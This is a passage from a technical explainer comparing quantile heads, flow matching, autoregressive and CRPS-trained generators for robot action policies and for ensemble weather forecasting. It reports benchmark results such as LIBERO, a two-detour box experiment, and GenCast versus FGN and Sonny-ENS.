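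The theorem assumes correct, fixed gaps and a smooth distribution with nonzero density at the median. The actual policy learns its gaps during training, and its levels extend to 0.025 and 0.975, well beyond what the theorem covers. Wide levels can even reduce efficiency. With double exponential errors, median regression was more efficient than composite quantile regression.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that most of the gain came from the other 20 quantiles' effect on the network's shared layers, rather than from their direct push on the median, which is the only effect the theorem describes. In one version, the losses of those quantiles could change the shared layers but could not push the median directly. Success was 98.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain over median-only training remained. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because this version also multiplied the median's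 own gradient by 21. Predicting the extra quantiles seems to have improved the network's features, much as Bellemare and colleagues had suggested for C51.

### Most robot benchmarks have one good answer

Executing the median worked on LIBERO because the benchmark rarely has two different good actions for the same situation. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, estimated how many clusters of actions the demonstrations contain for similar situations. The average was between 1.01 and 1.03 for LIBERO, and at most 1.23 for the other four simulated benchmarks. On these tasks, plain regression was competitive with policies that can represent several clusters.

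Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. On all four, a regression policy followed an invalid average path and never succeeded. Regression also scored 0% on a surgical robot task with two ways to grasp a piece of tissue. Policies that generate samples did better, but on the two tasks with 16 routes they succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time, even though they covered nearly every route.

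A robot also doesn't need to learn every good answer. On the tissue task, one generative policy learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time. Predicting the mean is a problem because the result is neither grasp.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 28 benchmarks. With the same networks, flow matching beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need precise insertion. Averaging 64 samples from the flow policy and executing the average lowered success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. If the policy had learned separate answers, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

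Pan and colleagues also collected Tool-Hang demonstrations from a deterministic policy, so that each situation had exactly one action. Flow matching still beat regression, 72% to 64%, a smaller lead than its 78% to 58% on human demonstrations. The researchers attribute the lack of conflicting answers to the size of the observations, which contain so many pixels and joint angles that two demonstrations almost never start from the same situation. A regression policy can therefore learn to go left in one situation and right in the other.

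They found that flow matching's advantage came from computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. A policy with two such steps matched it while predicting a conditional mean, so here, too, the advantage had little to do with learning a distribution.

### Two demonstrations and a box

To test their head on a case with two answers, Wang and colleagues scripted two demonstrations of a simulated robot putting alphabet soup in a basket. Both began with identical images, robot state and instruction, but on the way to the soup one detoured 11 cm to the left and the other 11 cm to the right. The researchers trained each head on these two demonstrations alone. They then built a second scene with a box on the direct path, recorded two new demonstrations with 15 cm detours and trained new copies of each head.

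They sampled from the quantile head in several ways. One draws a separate random level for each of the six motion coordinates. Another draws one level and uses it for all six. A weighted version of the shared-level method is more likely to draw levels where neighbouring quantiles lie close together, because demonstrations are common there. Every version keeps its levels fixed for the ten steps of a prediction. They ran each method 100 times from the starting state of the demonstrations.

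| Method | No box | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100% | 0% |
| Absolute error | 100% | 0% |
| Quantile head, median | 100% | 0% |
| Flow matching | 3% | 0% |
| Quantile head, independent levels | 87% | 4% |
| Quantile head, one shared level | 92% | 6% |
| Quantile head, one shared level, weighted | 95% | 13% |

Without the box, the average of the two detours is a straight path that works, and sampling only adds ways to fail. With the box, both regression heads and the median gave first commands between the two demonstrated ones, and all three policies failed. These policies are deterministic, so each 0% success rate comes from repeating the same failure 100 times.

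The quantile head kept both answers, which a mean prediction cannot do. Its samples clustered near both demonstrated commands, and among six successes with one shared quantile level, the robot passed the box three times on the left and three times on the right. The success rate was still poor, at 6% or 13%, and contact with the box did not count as a failure, so the robot may have touched the box even in successful runs.

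The experiment provides little evidence about whether quantiles can handle dependence between coordinates. Wang and colleagues chose the shared level themselves rather than having the network learn it. Sharing a level can work only if high values of one command go with high values of the others, and it would fail every time in the example with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Independent levels did almost as well here, at 4%. The 13% and 6% are also hard to tell apart with 100 runs each.

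The robot also has to stick to its choice. Each new prediction draws a new level that has a correlation of 0.9 with the last one, so the level stays on the same side of the median about 86% of the time. Once the robot has started to move, the images should in principle show which side it is on, but the network has little chance to learn that from two demonstrations. Joint samplers can also be inconsistent. In *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a driving policy that could choose left or right drove inconsistently in complex city traffic, and the researchers added a regression loss during training to steady it.

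Flow matching's 0% is the least informative number in the table because the method had not learned the basic task from two demonstrations. It succeeded in only 3% of runs even without the box, when driving straight at the soup was good enough. With more data, Datres and colleagues' flow policy succeeded in 100% of runs on the navigation task with two routes and 99% on the one with four.

### Generators that keep the coordinates together

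Flow matching learns the joint distribution by treating the whole action as one point. Training draws a random starting point z from a Gaussian, a demonstrated action a and a time t between 0 and 1. The network receives (1 − t)z + ta and learns to predict the direction a − z by minimizing squared error. Generation starts from a new random point and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1.

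*MARS Policy* (2026) points out that squared error averages here too. The random starting point preserves the separate answers. Suppose the process has reached (−0.5, 0.5) at t = ½. If it is heading to (−1, 1), it started at (0, 0). If it is heading to (1, −1), it started at (−2, 2), which is 55 times less likely. The average destination is therefore (−0.96, 0.96), close to a demonstrated action. The coordinates stay together because the network takes both as input at every step.

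A sampler is most likely to fail at starting points near the border between two answers. Datres and colleagues prove that a sampler whose output changes only gradually with the starting point cannot give much probability to many widely separated answers. To cover such answers, a sampler must either switch abruptly at the border or produce some actions in between. In their experiments, the flow policy switched sharply on the two easier navigation tasks. On the two tasks with 16 routes, it changed more gradually, and about half of the starting points they checked between two routes led to invalid paths. Success on those tasks fell to 47% and 41%.

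Diffusion models also turn noise into an action, by removing a little predicted noise at a time. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) treats both diffusion and flow matching as maps from a random input to an action. Both need several passes through the network to produce one action. Pan and colleagues used nine for flow matching and Wang and colleagues used ten, which is probably part of the reason their flow-matching episodes took twice as long as those with the quantile head.

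Autoregressive models divide each coordinate into bins and predict the bins one after another, each conditioned on the earlier choices. Once such a model has chosen −1 for the first coordinate of the obstacle example, it can learn that the second must be 1. It can therefore represent the dependence between coordinates exactly, up to the width of the bins. But a chunk of ten steps with seven commands each needs 70 sequential passes if each command gets its own token. In published LIBERO results collected by Wang and colleagues, the autoregressive models OpenVLA and π0-FAST succeeded 76.5% and 85.5% of the time. These scores are not a fair test of the method, because the two models differ from newer ones in much more than the action head.

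Finally, a network can take a random vector as an extra input and output all coordinates at once. Training uses the CRPS or a similar score to compare several outputs for the same observation with the actual outcome. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) notes that each sample then needs only one pass, which makes sampling much faster. Training takes more computation because every example needs at least two outputs, and a loss that scores each coordinate separately does not by itself make the coordinates consistent with one another. The largest tests of this approach have been in weather forecasting.

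### Why weather maps blur

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain tomorrow on either the western or the eastern valley, with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 10 mm in each valley. That outcome will not occur, and a flood warning set at 15 mm would not trigger in either valley. At longer lead times the storm has more possible positions, so the average spreads the rain over a wider area. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) describes this blurring as typical of models trained on squared error.

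Forecasters therefore run ensembles, which are sets of possible forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a physics-based model 50 times with small changes to the starting conditions and the physics. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, learns the joint distribution of the weather across the whole map and generates each forecast from random noise. It beat the European ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

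*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduces FGN, which is trained with the CRPS at each location instead.

1. Draw two random vectors of 32 numbers each.
2. Run the network on the same two recent weather maps with each vector, which gives two forecasts, x₁ and x₂.
3. For every variable at every location, compute ½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|, where y is the weather that followed.
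4. Minimise the weighted average over all locations and variables.

The first two terms reward forecasts close to the truth, and the last rewards the two forecasts for differing. On average over the random draws, the sum is the CRPS. (The version with two samples is unbiased, which the plain CRPS of a small ensemble is not.)

This loss scores each location separately. In the storm example, the CRPS is just as low if the forecast treats rain in the two valleys as independent, with both wet on a quarter of days and both dry on another quarter. Alet and colleagues give the extreme case of a separate model for every location. Each model is perfect on its own, but together they could not produce a sensible map.

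FGN still produces coherent maps. All the randomness in each step's 87 million outputs comes from a single vector of 32 numbers, which the network applies in the same way at every location. Changing the vector therefore tends to shift the whole weather pattern, such as the position of a storm, rather than the rain at one point. Alet and colleagues think that, under this restriction, the easiest way to get every location right is to model how locations depend on each other. They present this as intuition, not a guarantee. *STIPP* (2026), which forecasts weather at stations in the French Alps, also finds no theoretical guarantee but growing evidence that training on marginals works for weather.

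Robots rarely need to represent every good answer, since one good movement is enough. But if rain falls in the western valley only half the time, a forecaster who plans only for that outcome will be wrong the other half.

### How good the maps are

To test coherence, Alet and colleagues scored sums and maxima over areas from 120 km to about 3,800 km across. In the storm example, the total rain over both valleys is always 20 mm. A coherent ensemble predicts this total exactly, so its CRPS is 0. An ensemble that treats the valleys as independent predicts totals of 0, 20 or 40 mm and has a CRPS of 2.5 mm, even though the two ensembles score the same on each valley separately.

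FGN was trained only on marginals, while GenCast is a diffusion model trained on the joint distribution. On weather from 2023, FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of ordinary targets, with a CRPS 6.5% lower on average. It also did better on quantities that depend on the joint distribution. Its CRPS was 8.7% lower for area averages, 7.5% lower for area maxima and 4.8% lower for wind speed, which depends on two separately predicted wind components. FGN was eight times faster, taking just under a minute to make a 15-day forecast on one chip.

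FGN is larger than GenCast and combines four separately trained networks, so the loss is not the only difference between them. But a smaller version with a single network, trained one step at a time, still beat GenCast almost everywhere. Some of FGN's humidity maps show faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid, and Alet and colleagues suspect that the shared vector of 32 numbers may tie neighbouring locations together too tightly.

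Later systems suggest that a single small vector is not essential. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), the European Centre's AIFS-ENS adds independent noise at each of 40,320 points on its internal grid. Cheon's Sonny-ENS uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, during forecasting as well as training. It combines three networks that took 2.7 days in total to train on one graphics processor, compared with 490 chip-days for FGN.

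On 2022 weather, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than the European physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 targets, and its average over days 1 to 10 was 8.3% lower. It also beat the operational version of GenCast by 2.2%, but FGN's CRPS was 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS's. These comparisons favor Sonny-ENS because it started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also served as the truth, while the others started from the analyses available to forecasters at the time. Starting Sonny-ENS from such an analysis raised its CRPS by 9% to 14% on the first day, but by less than 1.5% after day ten. On 2020 weather, when GenCast also started from ERA5, its CRPS was 2.8% lower than Sonny-ENS's.

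Lang and colleagues tested whether a joint loss would be better by training the same model with the CRPS at each location, with the energy score for the whole map, and with an energy score for small neighbourhoods. Outside the tropics, the three versions had almost the same skill. In the tropics, the neighbourhood score did best and the whole-map score did somewhat worse than the CRPS. The models were small and used a coarse grid of about one degree, so the losses might differ more on a finer grid.

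*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) says that models trained on the CRPS tend to capture large patterns and miss small ones. Lang and colleagues found that both the CRPS and the whole-map energy score controlled small-scale variation poorly, so scoring the map jointly did not solve the problem.

Small-scale variation became much more realistic when each map was split into layers of detail, by smoothing it over about 100, 200, 400 and 800 km, and every layer was scored separately. The choice between the CRPS and the energy score then mattered less than the weight given to each layer. The operational AIFS ensemble now trains with a loss of this kind.
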